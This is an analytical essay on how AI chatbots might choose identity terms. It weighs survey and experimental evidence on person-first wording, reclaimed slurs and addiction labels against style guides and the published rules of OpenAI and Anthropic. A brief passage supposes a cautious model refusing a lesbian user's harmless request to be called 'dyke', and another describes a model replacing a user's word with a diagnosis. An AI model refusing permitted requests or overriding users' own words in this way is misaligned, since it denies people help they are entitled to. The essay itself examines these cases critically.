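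Bosman and Thijs also found that respondents who felt connected to the autism community, and those who had spent a larger share of their lives without a diagnosis, were less likely to think that person-first wording reduces prejudice or does justice to autistic people's identity. Respondents with these doubts liked person-first wording less and identity-first wording more. Because everyone answered only once, the study can't show whether belonging to the community changes people's preferences or whether people with certain preferences join it.

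Data from the register suggest that a developer would do badly at guessing a user's preference from traits such as age or IQ. Younger adults, and those who reported more autistic traits or a higher IQ, were somewhat more likely to choose identity-first wording. But the age difference was small, with an average of 42.5 years for those who chose identity-first wording and 45.6 for those who chose person-first. Together, all the traits the researchers measured explained only about 6% of the variation in choice, by a standard measure.

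*Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language* (Schuck, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete review of this research, covering 19 studies with 6,350 autistic participants. Fourteen of the studies asked which term people preferred, and in ten of those more people chose identity-first wording. Two studies that found the opposite were in Dutch. Even in those ten, between 4% and 39% of participants favoured person-first wording, and in the six studies that allowed "no preference" or "either", between 4% and 37% chose one of those answers. The reviewers conclude that there is no consensus on either form. The results are still a reasonable basis for using identity-first wording as the default in English, but not for treating person-first wording as a mistake.

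All 19 studies took place online, and the reviewers think that few participants had an intellectual disability. In the Dutch register, only 27 of the 1,019 adults who reported an IQ put it at 85 or below. This gap matters less for a chatbot than for a government leaflet, since people who can type to a chatbot can usually fill in an online form. But parents and carers also write to chatbots about people who can do neither, and these surveys provide very little evidence of which terms those people would prefer.

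### How many people each default would miss

For a model that uses one default for everybody, the American and Dutch samples allow a rough calculation of how many autistic adults had chosen the other form.

| Default term | American adults missed (of 299) | Dutch adults missed (of 1,026) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-first | 39 (13%) | 701 (68.3%) |
| Person-first | 260 (87%) | 233 (22.7%) |

The table leaves out the 92 Dutch adults who gave another answer or had no clear preference. If a developer had equal numbers of American and Dutch users, and these samples represented them, an identity-first default would use a form that about 41% of users did not put first. The figure would be about 55% with a person-first default and about 18% if the default depended on the user's language. Some of the affected users would be annoyed and others would not notice.

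These numbers apply before the user has said anything. Once she writes "I'm autistic", the model has some evidence about her in particular, and Bayes' rule shows how much difference it should make:

odds after = odds before × (how often people who prefer identity-first wording write "I'm autistic" ÷ how often people who prefer person-first wording write it)

In the Dutch sample, 233 people preferred identity-first wording and 701 preferred person-first, so before a user writes anything, the odds that they prefer identity-first are about one to three. The user's sentence should change the model's default if people who prefer identity-first wording are more than about three times as likely to write it as people who prefer person-first. None of these surveys measured that ratio. If, for example, 90% of the first group would write the Dutch for "I'm autistic", and 20% of the second group would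 too because it is short, the ratio is 4.5 and the odds become about three to two in favour of identity-first wording. The model should then switch, although it will still be wrong about two in five of the people who write this.

For an American user, the same sentence only strengthens a default that was already likely to be right, raising the odds from about 7 to 1 up to 30 to 1. An American who writes "I have autism" is a harder case. If 80% of people who prefer person-first wording would write that, and 10% of those who prefer identity-first, person-first wording becomes the better guess, with a 54% chance of being right. If 20% of the identity-first group would write it, identity-first wording is still the better guess. Keating's results make 20% plausible, since more people accepted "has autism" than "person with autism". The model can avoid guessing by keeping the user's verb and writing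 "because you have autism" instead of choosing a noun phrase.

An explicit request is much stronger evidence. Hardly anyone who prefers "person with autism" would write "please call me autistic", so the starting odds stop mattering and a model that follows the request will almost always use the right term. Asking works the same way. *Experiences of Autism Acceptance and Mental Health in Autistic Adults* asked each participant at the start which form they preferred, and 62% chose identity-first. The online questionnaire then used each person's choice in its questions where appropriate.

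### Other disabilities

The autism results do not carry over to disability in general. In *Should I Say “Disabled People” or “People with Disabilities”?*, Sharif, McCall and Bolante (2022) surveyed 519 disabled people from 23 countries and reported that 49% preferred identity-first wording, 33% preferred person-first and 18% had no preference. Their detailed analysis covers the 491 respondents from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. Preferences varied with the type of disability.

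| Type of disability | Identity-first | Person-first | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 71.4% | 16.1% | 12.5% |
| Auditory | 58.0% | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Mental health | 57.4% | 27.9% | 14.8% |
| Visual | 39.9% | 31.0% | 29.0% |
| Chronic illness | 43.6% | 46.3% | 10.1% |
| Mobility | 39.4% | 46.2% | 14.4% |

The headline figures overstate the lead of identity-first wording. They come from 895 observations on those 491 people, so someone with several disabilities counts several times. The breakdown by country counts each person once, and adding up the countries gives 42% for identity-first wording, 38% for person-first and 20% with no preference.

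The apparent difference between British and American preferences may largely be due to who answered the survey. Most British respondents with a preference chose person-first wording, which is surprising given how many British campaigners say "disabled people". But 90 of the 112 British respondents had a chronic illness, compared with 57 of the 365 Americans. Among respondents aged 18 to 25, 60.7% preferred identity-first wording, but only 3 of the 18 people over 70 did.

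Some people prefer different forms for different conditions or settings. One of Sharif's respondents preferred identity-first wording for her autism because she did not want others to treat it like a disease, but person-first wording for her anxiety and ADHD. Another said "blind person" informally and "person with a disability" at work. If the woman with the transport letter also mentions her anxiety, a model should not call her "an anxious person" just because she said "I'm autistic".

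### Words for oneself and words from others

People often don't want others to use the words they use for themselves, although the calculation for "I'm autistic" assumed that they do. One of Bosman and Thijs's respondents gave a reason: "When I say it myself, I know what I mean." Grech, Koller and Olley (2024), in *Person-first and identity-first disability language*, surveyed 875 people with a disability or other health condition, recruited through social media and support organisations. When referring to themselves, 42.2% mostly used identity-first wording and 34.1% person-first. When referring to others, the figures were 26.6% and 39.4%. Respondents also considered identity-first wording more appropriate from disabled people, their families and their friends than from health professionals, teachers, journalists or the general public. Many users would probably group a chatbot with the professionals.

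Addiction is the clearest example. *In their own words* reports that more than 70% of 263 people who used heroin called themselves addicts. They used the word most at meetings of 12-step groups, which are modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. But they most often preferred other people to call them a "person who uses drugs". The Recovery Research Institute's *How to refer to individuals with heroin use disorder* adds that 41.6% included "heroin addict" among the labels they preferred from others, while 17.1% never wanted to hear it.

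The form of the questions may have widened this gap. According to the Recovery Research Institute, interviewers first asked people to name in their own words the label they used "in your own head", and then read out 12 options for what others should call them. People may well choose "person who uses drugs" from a list even though few would come up with it unprompted. The question format does not explain the 17.1%, who rejected a label very close to the one most of the sample used for themselves.

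A smaller survey found a similar reluctance. HECAOD's *The association between affirming language, self-compassion, stigma and recovery capital* describes 59 people connected with recovery programmes at American colleges, about half of whom used 12-step approaches. 38.9% were comfortable with others calling them an "addict" or "alcoholic", compared with 64.7% for "person in recovery". According to *Key Terms and Concepts in Alcohol Use and Problems*, members of Alcoholics Anonymous call themselves alcoholics partly to express their determination to overcome denial and their sense of belonging with other members, but many people who leave do so because they struggle with the label. As with "dyke", a user who calls herself an alcoholic and asks for a letter to her sister can expect the model to use the word in the letter, but not necessarily in its own advice. "Weddings may be difficult while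 you're not drinking" is also more useful advice than "as an alcoholic, you may find weddings difficult".

Some people use "Latinx" as a gender-neutral alternative to "Latino" and "Latina". *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noé-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,078 Hispanic adults. The survey used panels recruited at random from residential addresses, so its percentages are a better guide to the whole population than those from the convenience samples. It found that 47% had heard of "Latinx", and 75% of those said people should not use it to describe the Hispanic or Latino population. Only 4% had ever used it to describe themselves, though this rose to 13% among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents.

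"Latinx" would therefore be a poor default. When respondents chose a term for the whole group, 81% preferred "Hispanic" or "Latino", 15% had no preference, and 3% preferred "Latinx" or "Latine", a newer alternative. But the 4% of Hispanic adults who use "Latinx" are about 1.9 million people, and a model that corrects one of them to "Latino" may be assigning a gender that the person meant to leave out.

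Only 24% of people who had called themselves "Latinx" preferred it or "Latine" for the whole population. So a model could reasonably write "as a Latinx student, you can apply" to a user who has used the word, and "Hispanic students" when giving enrolment figures. Some of the 4% who had called themselves "Latinx" may have done so only once, perhaps on a form that offered no other term, so they might not choose it today.

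### What books and news articles print

Surveys record the terms people say they prefer, which can differ a good deal from those in a model's training text. Sharif and colleagues also counted phrases in 11,536 abstracts from two computing conferences between 2000 and 2021, and found person-first wording in 54.4% of cases. In *Who you are or what you have*, Kang, Baes and colleagues (2026) counted on a much larger scale, using Google Books (more than eight million digitised books) for 1980 to 2019 and a collection of online news and magazine articles from 20 countries for 2010 to 2025.

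They chose 15 conditions, most of them related to mental health, along with diabetes, disability, epilepsy and obesity. For each condition and year they counted four phrases, such as "autistic person", "autistic people", "person with autism" and "people with autism". They then calculated an index, separately for singular and plural:

index = identity-first phrases ÷ (identity-first phrases + person-first phrases)

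The index ranges from 0, if every phrase was person-first, to 1, if every phrase was identity-first. If one year's books contained "schizophrenic person" 30 times and "person with schizophrenia" 70 times, the index would be 0.3.

In books, the average index for plural phrases fell from about 0.62 in 1980 to 0.32 in 2019, and for singular phrases from 0.81 to 0.51. Most of the fall came early. Kang and colleagues fitted this curve to the yearly figures:

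index = 0.387 + 0.172s − 0.088z + 0.032z²

Here s is 1 for singular phrases and 0 for plural ones, and z is the distance from the middle of the period in units of about eleven and a half years. The negative term makes the curve fall over time, and the squared term flattens it. The curve reaches its lowest point around 2015 and rises by less than half a percentage point by 2019, so the decline slowed and stopped without reversing. In the news articles, the average showed no significant trend between 2010 and 2025.

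There are large differences between conditions that aren't visible in the average. In books, the curve for autism turns upwards around 2006, though the exact year depends on the shape of curve the researchers chose, and by 2019 it has recovered about a quarter of its loss since 1980. The upturn continues in the news. Between 2010 and 2025, the researchers' estimates imply a rise there of roughly 18 percentage points for autism and 21 for alcoholism, and a fall of about 33 for obesity. The estimates for single conditions are rough because some of these phrases were rare in the news in some years.

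Differences between conditions accounted for about 78% of the variation in the books and 58% in the news. "Depressed person" remained much more common than "person with depression", while "person with epilepsy" was still more common than "epileptic person". A model that reproduces printed usage will therefore follow no single rule, and may write "depressed people" and "people with epilepsy" in the same paragraph.

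Writers used identity-first wording more often for one person than for a group, by about 17 percentage points in books and 24 in news, which may help explain the reply about crowded buses. A model that reproduces this pattern could call the woman "an autistic person" and then describe what "people with autism" find difficult, without any instruction to prefer either form. Kang and colleagues suggest that surveys should ask about groups as well as individuals, since people may want different wording for each.

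Advocacy for person-first wording in the 1980s and for identity-first wording more recently broadly fits these trends, but the counts cannot show that it caused them. The decline in books began to slow in the 1990s, long before the American Psychological Association endorsed identity-first wording in 2020. The average also gives bulimia as much weight as disability, although people write about disability far more often, so it does not describe the mix of phrases a model would be trained on in the same books.

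The search also left out many ways of naming people, including "the disabled", "woman with anorexia" and "autistics". This matters most for alcoholism. For the index, the researchers compared "alcoholic person" with "person with alcoholism", but they did not count "an alcoholic", which sounds more natural than either and is what members of Alcoholics Anonymous call themselves.

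## Experiments on how identity terms affect the people who hear them

Institutions often justify their rules about wording by saying that the wrong words cause prejudice. In the editorial *Stigma*, Zwick, Appleseth and Arndt (2020) cite "consistent evidence" that loaded words affect how people react to someone with a substance use disorder, and they ask everyone to choose their words accordingly. If such effects are large and general, a model may have a reason to replace a user's own word in text that other people will read, even if she prefers it.

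### Person-first wording

The most careful test is *Does attitude importance moderate the effects of person-first language?* (Schumann and Zohny, 2025), a registered report, which means a journal reviewed its predictions and methods before the researchers collected any data. They randomly assigned 681 adults in the United Kingdom to answer the same questions about one of five groups: "violent criminals", "people who have committed a violent crime", "the physically disabled", "people with a physical disability" or "most people". Participants rated how well traits such as "arrogant" and "open-minded" fitted the group, and said whether they would feel afraid or disgusted and whether they would work with, live near or date its members.

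In the plan they published in March 2024, Schumann and Zohny predicted that person-first wording would improve attitudes to both groups, with a larger improvement for disabled people. They reasoned that people care more about their attitudes to violent crime and so change them less easily. The averages below come from the 522 people in the final analysis. Higher numbers are better only in the top row.

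| Rating, from 1 to 5 | "Violent criminals" | "People who have committed a violent crime" | "The physically disabled" | "People with a physical disability" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive traits | 2.63 | 2.58 | 3.79 | 3.49 |
| Negative traits | 3.88 | 3.49 | 1.65 | 1.85 |
| Dehumanisation | 3.50 | 3.40 | 2.21 | 2.38 |
| Fear, upset and disgust | 4.25 | 3.86 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Reluctance to have contact | 4.50 | 4.08 | 1.71 | 1.79 |

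Psychologists usually express the size of such differences as Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two averages ÷ standard deviation of individual answers

For negative traits in the crime groups, the difference is 0.39 and the standard deviation is about 0.74, so d is about 0.53. If one reader from each group were picked at random, the reader of "violent criminals" would give the harsher rating roughly 65% of the time. For fear and disgust, d is about 0.51, and for reluctance to have contact it is about 0.61. Person-first wording made no significant difference to positive traits or dehumanisation.

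The prediction failed for disability. Person-first wording slightly lowered ratings for positive traits (d about 0.42), slightly raised dehumanisation (about 0.33), and had no significant effect on the other outcomes. The evidence for the rise in dehumanisation is weak because the result misses the stricter threshold, adjusted for testing five outcomes, that the researchers used to plan the sample. Average fear and disgust scores were already close to the minimum, so they had little room to fall. Participants also rated both disability groups well above "most people" on positive traits, so some may have been trying to be kind.

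Schumann and Zohny suggest that person-first wording may work better for things people think can change, such as criminal behaviour. It may also remind readers that a group is stigmatised, as Gernsbacher feared. But the experiment doesn't show why the results differed, because the phrases in each pair differ in more than word order. "Violent criminals" describes what people are like now, while "people who have committed a violent crime" could include someone who threw one punch twenty years ago. Many supporters of identity-first language also dislike "the physically disabled" and would write "disabled people", which the experiment didn't test.

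The effect for crime may be inflated because the researchers excluded participants who misremembered the phrase they had read. Of the 136 participants who had answered questions about "people who have committed a violent crime", 47 later recalled the phrase as "violent criminals". Nobody in the "violent criminals" group made the opposite mistake. Readers who remembered the longer phrase may have been more sympathetic to begin with. The results were largely the same in an analysis that kept 673 of the 681 participants, so the exclusions probably don't explain the whole difference. These errors also suggest that about a third of readers replaced the longer phrase with the blunter one within minutes, even though the questionnaire had repeated the longer one 15 times.

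### "Substance abuser" and "addict"

The experiment that addiction organisations cite most often has narrower results than the editorial implies. Kelly and Westerhoff, in *Does it matter how we refer to individuals with substance-related conditions?* (2010), gave 516 clinicians at two mental health conferences a short description of a person with drug or alcohol problems. Half read about "a substance abuser" and half about someone "having a substance use disorder". Those who read "substance abuser" agreed more strongly that the person was to blame and deserved punishment. The two groups did not differ in how much they saw him as a threat to others or as a victim who needed treatment.

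A companion study by Kelly, Dow and Westerhoff showed participants both labels. Recovery Research Institute's *The real stigma of substance use disorders* explains that participants chose which of the two people fitted each statement, though they could pick both or neither. This design is less convincing because someone who sees both labels can guess what the researchers are interested in and look for a difference, whereas someone reading a letter sees only one label.

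Later experiments had similar results. One, reviewed by Schumann and Zohny, used a timed sorting task to measure automatic associations. It found more negative associations with "substance abuser" than with "person with substance use disorder" (d = 0.39). Another, by Baker and colleagues, found that participants were less sympathetic and less willing to help when people were called "addicts" rather than "people with addiction" (d = 0.61).

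The comparison with "substance abuser" doesn't show that word order matters, because it also replaces "abuse" with "disorder". Zwick and colleagues point out that people rate the word "abuse" as about as unpleasant as "asphyxiation". "Disorder" also suggests a diagnosis, and a clinician may reasonably think someone with a diagnosis is less to blame. A better test would include "person who abuses substances", which puts the person first and keeps the unpleasant word. Baker's comparison comes closer to this because both terms share the root "addict", but it compares a noun with a longer phrase and doesn't test whether "addicted people" would do as well as "people with addiction".

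An older experiment by the speech researcher Kenneth St. Louis supports the idea that the choice of word matters more than word order. According to Schumann and Zohny, St. Louis compared twelve pairs of terms and found that person-first wording gave a better impression in only two, "person with leprosy" against "leper" and "person with psychosis" against "psychotic". "Leper" and "psychotic" are both nouns that people also use as insults. "Autistic person" combines an adjective and a noun, like "tall person", and these results give little reason to expect it to make readers more prejudiced than "person with autism" does.

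### Calling oneself by a slur

Experiments on reclaimed words test whether a slur can have good effects when members of the group it targets use it. *The Reappropriation of Stigmatizing Labels* (Galinsky and colleagues, 2013) reports ten of them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How To Defuse a Hateful Slur*, the researchers first asked volunteers to name a slur for their own group, then had half recall a time when the group had power and half a time when it had none. Those who recalled the group having power were more willing to apply the slur to themselves. In later experiments, people felt more powerful after labelling themselves with a slur, and observers saw them and their group as more powerful and the word as less negative. Neutral labels such as "woman" and "straight" had no such effects.

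Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues (2024), in *From self to ingroup reclaiming of homophobic epithets*, report that the two experiments closest to their own averaged about 74 participants, split between two conditions, and found effects between 0.52 and 0.65. With 37 people in each condition, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if its true size is about 0.65. Experiments this small could easily have missed the effects they reported, so it was worth repeating them with more participants.

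This team, led by the psychologist Mauro Bianchi (no connection with Claudia Bianchi's irony account), asked 158 gay men in Portugal and on a British survey platform to recall a time when they had called themselves a homophobic slur, or when another gay man or a heterosexual man had called them one. Each man was assigned one of these three speakers. On a scale from 1 to 7, the men rated the word's negativity at 4.33 when they had said it themselves, 3.93 when another gay man had said it and 6.25 when a heterosexual man had. Their ratings of how powerful they had felt were 5.19, 4.24 and 2.92, in the same order. A second study, in which 99 gay men each recalled all three kinds of occasion, found a similar pattern.

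The study does not show that a model, as an outsider, should never use a reclaimed slur. The men were recalling real events, and the heterosexual speakers had usually meant harm. When the researchers classified the descriptions, 62 of the 73 memories of heterosexual speakers in the first study were plainly insults or attacks, and none was an example of reclaiming. The study therefore compares friendly uses by gay men with mostly hostile uses by heterosexual men. It includes almost no cases comparable to a model using "dyke" because a lesbian has asked it to.

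*When is Self-labeling Seen as Reclaiming?* (Sturaro, Suitner and Fasoli, 2023) showed 407 Italians a picture of Marco, a 27-year-old at a Pride parade, whose sign said in Italian either "I am gay" or the same statement with a slur in place of "gay". Half of the participants learned that Marco was gay and half that he was a heterosexual supporter. Participants from sexual minorities found the slur less offensive from the gay Marco, while heterosexual participants made no significant distinction. Both groups tended to see the gay Marco as more powerful, but the slur did not increase his perceived power, which does not fit Galinsky's results. Participants' answers to the questions about power were not very consistent with one another, so the questions may have measured power badly.

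### Overhearing other people's reclaimed slurs

In *Reclaimed Homophobic Hate Speech Backfires* (2026), Puchała, Bilewicz and Świderska tested how hearing reclaimed slurs affects bystanders. According to Petrova's *Reclaimed hate speech backfires by desensitizing listeners, study finds* (2026), they told 489 heterosexual Poles that the study was testing software for cleaning up recordings made in noisy places. Some participants heard neutral remarks about gay people. Others heard a homophobic slur and were told that the recording came from either a Pride parade or an unspecified public gathering. Everyone then heard new recordings of ordinary hate speech, rated how offensive it was, and answered questions about accepting gay people.

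Conservative and moderate participants who had heard the slur "at Pride" found the later hate speech less offensive than those who had heard neutral remarks. They also said they were less accepting, for example of having a gay neighbour. The effect was not significant among liberals. A second experiment with 242 conservatives found the same desensitisation.

This is compatible with Galinsky's finding that a slur seems less negative after a member of the group has claimed it. If the word seems milder, a bigot who uses it may seem milder too.

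The third experiment had 181 gay participants. Their mood fell about as much after they heard the slur in the Pride setting as after ordinary hate speech, and software that analysed their facial expressions found similar levels of negative emotion. Hearing the reclaimed use first did not protect them from the insults that followed. Neither kind of recording changed their sense of power or made them more ashamed of being gay. Poland restricts gay rights more than many countries do, and people elsewhere may react differently. The participants also overheard strangers, so they had no say in whether anyone used the word.

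### When only the user is listening

The experiments on crime, addiction and desensitisation measured what people think of somebody else, so most of this evidence doesn't apply to a private chat. When a user writes "I'm an addict" and asks how to sleep better, any effect of the term on her sympathy for addicts in general doesn't matter to the answer. Correcting her wording wouldn't protect her from other people's prejudice either, because nobody else is reading the chat.

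The closest evidence on how a user might react to a model's word for her identity comes from *Extending the Social Category Label Effect to Stigmatized Groups* (Matsick, Kruk and colleagues, 2022), which studied the word "homosexual". Many gay people associate that word with the time when doctors treated them as ill. In one experiment, 293 people read a text-message conversation in which someone described coworkers either as "homosexuals" or as "lesbian and gay people". Lesbian and gay readers had a lower opinion of the person who wrote "homosexuals", partly because they assumed that person was less supportive of them.

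Another of their experiments used a form that asked about sexual orientation. Lesbian and gay participants rated how much they liked the form at an average of 3.32 out of 5 when it said "homosexual" and 3.91 when it said "lesbian/gay". They also expected a doctor's office that used the "homosexual" version to be less welcoming. Heterosexual participants' ratings hardly differed between the two versions. A developer that tested its assistant's wording mainly on heterosexual people would probably miss the problem.

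The word "homosexual" seems to affect what people think of whoever uses it more than how they feel about themselves. When Matsick and colleagues used "homosexual" in questionnaires about well-being and identity, answers did not differ significantly on 11 of the 14 measures, and people who read the word gave slightly more positive answers on the other three. So a model that replaces "gay" with "homosexual" is more likely to lose a user's trust than to damage his self-esteem. These averages come from people who had not chosen the word, so a man who calls himself homosexual may react in the opposite way.

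The fall in mood among gay participants in Puchała's study of slurs is also a reason for a model not to volunteer a reclaimed slur, even in a friendly tone, to a user who has only mentioned being gay. It is much weaker evidence about a user who has asked for the word. That user's reasons matter too. *Development and validation of the Motivation for Language Reclamation Scale (MLRS)* distinguishes between regaining control, humour and strengthening relationships within the community as motives for reclaiming language. If a lesbian user asks for the word, a model can follow her instruction or go along with a joke, but it can't offer the closeness she might feel when another lesbian uses it.

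### When other people will read the text

When the model writes for publication, its words also affect bystanders, and the effect depends on who they are. *I am, I am not* (Cheng, Whitson and Wang, 2025) compared people who claimed a slur ("I am X") with people who rejected it ("I am not X") in seven studies. Kellogg Insight's *To Reclaim a Slur or Reject It?* (2026) reports that observers found the word less negative when someone claimed it, but found the person less likeable and less worthy of a job or promotion. In one study, participants chatted online with "Minji", who mentioned a blog with an anti-Asian slur in its title. They were less willing to let her lead a joint task if the title claimed the slur than if it rejected it. The backlash came mainly from people who thought existing social hierarchies were fair.

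This bears on Jo, the carpenter who wants "I'm a dyke" in her bio, but less directly than it seems. Her realistic alternatives are "I'm a lesbian" or no label, not "I'm not a dyke", and the studies don't show how much worse readers would react to the slur than to the neutral word. If the bio is for a queer arts festival, the model has little reason to raise the matter. If it is for a job application, the model could write what she asked for and mention once that some employers may react badly.

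None of these experiments gives the model a reason to change "I am autistic" to "I am a person with autism" in the woman's application for disability transport. They didn't test those phrases on officials, and the closest result, on physical disability, slightly favoured the identity-first form. But "addict" reduced sympathy in Baker's experiment, so a man who writes "I'm an addict" in a letter to a judge would probably want to know about that result before he signs, though the wording is still his decision.

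A default term is easier to justify when the model writes about people who are not in the conversation. If a charity asks for a leaflet on housing former prisoners, the model does not know what those prisoners call themselves. "People who have committed a violent crime" is a sensible choice there because it made British readers somewhat less hostile than "violent criminals" did. It is also more accurate for people whose crimes are in the past.

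## Written rules from style guides, AI developers and governments

Style guides mostly address people who write about somebody else, such as a psychologist describing the participants in a study or a reporter describing a man in the news. A developer that copies a guide's rule into a model's instructions may therefore apply it to cases the guide's editors never had in mind, such as a user who asks for a letter about herself.

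### Style guides

The American Psychological Association has changed its advice the most. When Dunn and Andrews argued for using both forms in *Person-first and identity-first language* (2015), the association still recommended person-first wording for disability in speech and print. The seventh edition of its manual (2020) accepts both. According to *APA 7 Bias Free Language Guidelines* (2025), a university handout, writers may use either form or mix them unless they know that a group clearly prefers one. The association's *Inclusive Language Guidelines*, as quoted by the editing company LetPub, mention cultural pride as a reason for the identity-first form, as Dunn and Andrews did.

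The exception for groups with a clear preference is hard to apply to autism. Most autistic adults surveyed in English prefer identity-first wording, but a sizeable minority do not, and careful authors could disagree about whether that preference is clear enough. A group's preference also does not settle what to call one of its members. The manual has a broader principle for this, that the preference disabled people express about their identification "supersedes matters of style". A man who says "I have autism" has expressed such a preference, so the natural reading is that an author should use his wording rather than the majority's.

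The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms use, tells journalists to ask people how they want to be described, and to use person-first wording for groups and for individuals whose preference they can't find out. The Modern Language Association gives nearly the same advice in the ninth edition of its handbook. According to Proofed, an editing company, the association tells authors to ask the person or group, and treats person-first wording as generally more respectful if no preference is known.

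The American Medical Association's manual, which *JAMA* and many other medical journals follow, is stricter. It warns authors against equating people with their diseases and tells them to put the person first, so "epileptics" becomes "people with epilepsy". An author who applies this rule mechanically will write "a woman with autism" about a patient who calls herself autistic, unless quoting her.

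The National Center on Disability and Journalism, based at Arizona State University, used to recommend person-first wording as a default. It dropped that default after many disabled readers objected, and now advises journalists to ask people which wording they prefer. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network, run by autistic people, uses identity-first wording in its publications.

| Guide | Wording when nobody has stated a preference | Room for the person's own word |
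|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association | Either form, unless the group clearly prefers one | The person's expressed preference comes first |
| American Medical Association | Person-first | Little, outside quotations |
| Associated Press | Person-first | Ask, and use the answer |
| Modern Language Association | Person-first | Ask, and use the answer |
| National Center on Disability and Journalism | No default | Ask, and use the answer |

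Guides to the language of addiction list words to replace, but some also defer to the terms people choose for themselves. Two US government research agencies, the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism and its counterpart for drugs, the National Institute on Drug Abuse, recommend "person with alcohol use disorder" in place of "alcoholic". The drug abuse institute also tells readers to let individuals choose how others describe them. The Associated Press advises journalists to avoid "alcoholic" and "addict" except in quotations, in the names of organisations such as Alcoholics Anonymous, and for people who prefer those terms for themselves.

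The closest case in these guides to the woman's transport letter is quotation. A reporter who prefers "person with autism" still may not substitute it when quoting someone who said "I'm autistic". The same reasoning applies to a letter drafted in the woman's voice, so even the strictest guide gives little support for changing her word.

The advice to ask is less useful to a model than to a journalist. A journalist asks once, during an interview, and publishes the answer to thousands of readers, while a model would have to ask every user who mentioned a disability.

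### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI has written rules on slurs and general principles on most other wording. The details are clearest in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which the company has since updated more than once. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October 2026 version with the one before it and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. But OpenAI has moved and reworded a good deal of the text, so the examples below show how the company has approached these cases and may not match the current version.

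The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs. This is a root-level rule, so no user or operator can override it. OpenAI allows a model to discuss or depict hateful language for critical or educational purposes, so a user can ask what a slur means or why it hurts.

OpenAI's section on hateful content doesn't mention reclaimed terms, so the rule can be read in two ways. If it covers only hateful content, it doesn't apply to Jo's "I'm a dyke, a carpenter and a terrible cook", since she isn't attacking anyone. If it covers every slur, she has to rely on an exception that lets a model translate, summarise or correct text the user has supplied, even when that text contains restricted material. Under that exception, a model could fix the commas in a bio Jo had drafted. It is less clear that the model could write her a new one,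 because OpenAI says the output should contain only material drawn from the user's input.

Jo's request that the model call her a dyke is harder still. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should agree to roast a computer science professor who describes himself as short and balding. OpenAI labels the example as roasting on characteristics that are not protected, but sexual orientation is protected. A cautious model would probably decline Jo's request, even though she wants the word as a sign of affection and the professor asked for insults.

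For mental health, OpenAI told models in 2025 to avoid stigmatizing the user and to avoid providing diagnoses, but it didn't list any stigmatizing words. These instructions can conflict with the advice of the addiction institutes, because "alcohol use disorder" is a diagnosis with clinical criteria. If a user who has never seen a doctor about their drinking writes "I'm an alcoholic" and the model answers "as a person with alcohol use disorder," it replaces the user's own word with a diagnosis that nobody has made.

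In one example in the 2025 version, the model does drop the user's word. The user writes "I hate how fat I am" and asks how to starve without anyone noticing. OpenAI's approved reply refers to the user's negative feelings about their body without repeating "fat". This is sensible because the user is using the word against themselves. The example would be a poor guide for answering someone who cheerfully calls herself fat and wants advice on hiking boots.

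Pronouns come up in an OpenAI example in which a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. The approved reply is "Yes". The example is meant to discourage evasive answers, and it gives almost no guidance on which pronouns a model should use for an ordinary user. OpenAI's fairness rule is more useful for that, because it requires a model to apply the same standards to similar cases, for example by giving identical marks to two students, Mike and Maria, who submit identical proofs. A model that wrote that one woman "is a woman" and another "identifies as a woman" would seem to break this rule.

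Most cases therefore depend on OpenAI's general principles. According to Newsroom America's summary of the October 2026 version, the model should not use its guess about what a user would like to hear to infer that she wants a particular perspective. OpenAI has also added a default on following relevant social norms, which could support either side in a dispute about terms. The norm among clinical staff is to write "person with alcohol use disorder", while members of Alcoholics Anonymous introduce themselves as alcoholics, so the relevant norm depends on where the user will be speaking.

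OpenAI's principle on human agency more directly supports using the user's own word. Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for the person's. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations the user may have missed and then leave the decision to her. A model that replaces "alcoholic" without comment, assuming the user would prefer a kinder word if she thought about it, substitutes its judgment for hers in a small way.

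OpenAI also argues that if it trained models to obey or ignore instructions based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument for restraint is about instructions in general, but it applies well to contested terms, because one company's preferred word could reach an enormous number of conversations. Restraint doesn't fully solve the problem, since a model has to use some word before the user has expressed a preference.

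### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic relies more on judgment than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as built on rules of action and Anthropic's as built on character. The section on genuine helpfulness in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists things Claude should pay attention to, several of which are relevant to how users describe themselves. It has no rule about names, pronouns or labels.

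Anthropic says Claude should interpret a user's immediate request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Its example is a user who wants help with the flow of an essay and probably does not want changes to its content. A user who doesn't consider "autistic" and "with autism" equivalent would see replacing one with the other as a change of content, even though someone who does would see it as a change of flow. Since the user may not consider them equivalent, it is safer to leave the word alone.

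Anthropic asks Claude to attend to what it calls background desiderata, the standards a user expects a response to meet but might not think to mention. A programmer who asks for help in one programming language doesn't expect an answer in another. Similarly, a user who has written "autistic" three times might reasonably expect the response to use that word. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", which clearly include what to call oneself. Claude should voice any concerns it has and then do the task as asked.

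Anthropic limits this deference. It wants Claude to care about users' long-term wellbeing and avoid sycophancy, but it also describes paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. Claude could mention once that some employers react badly to a slur in a bio, but it would be moralizing to add a paragraph on why the user should think better of herself.

Claude's constitution comes closest to a rule on wording where it discusses politics. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes the constitution's aim that people "across the political spectrum" should see Claude as fair, and its instruction to avoid unsolicited political opinions. Anthropic also asks Claude to choose neutral terms over politically loaded ones where possible. That works when one term is plainly neutral, but it helps less when each side thinks the other's term is loaded, as with "person with autism" for some autistic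 people and "transsexual" for many trans people. In those cases a model can leave out the label or attribute it to the person who uses it.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

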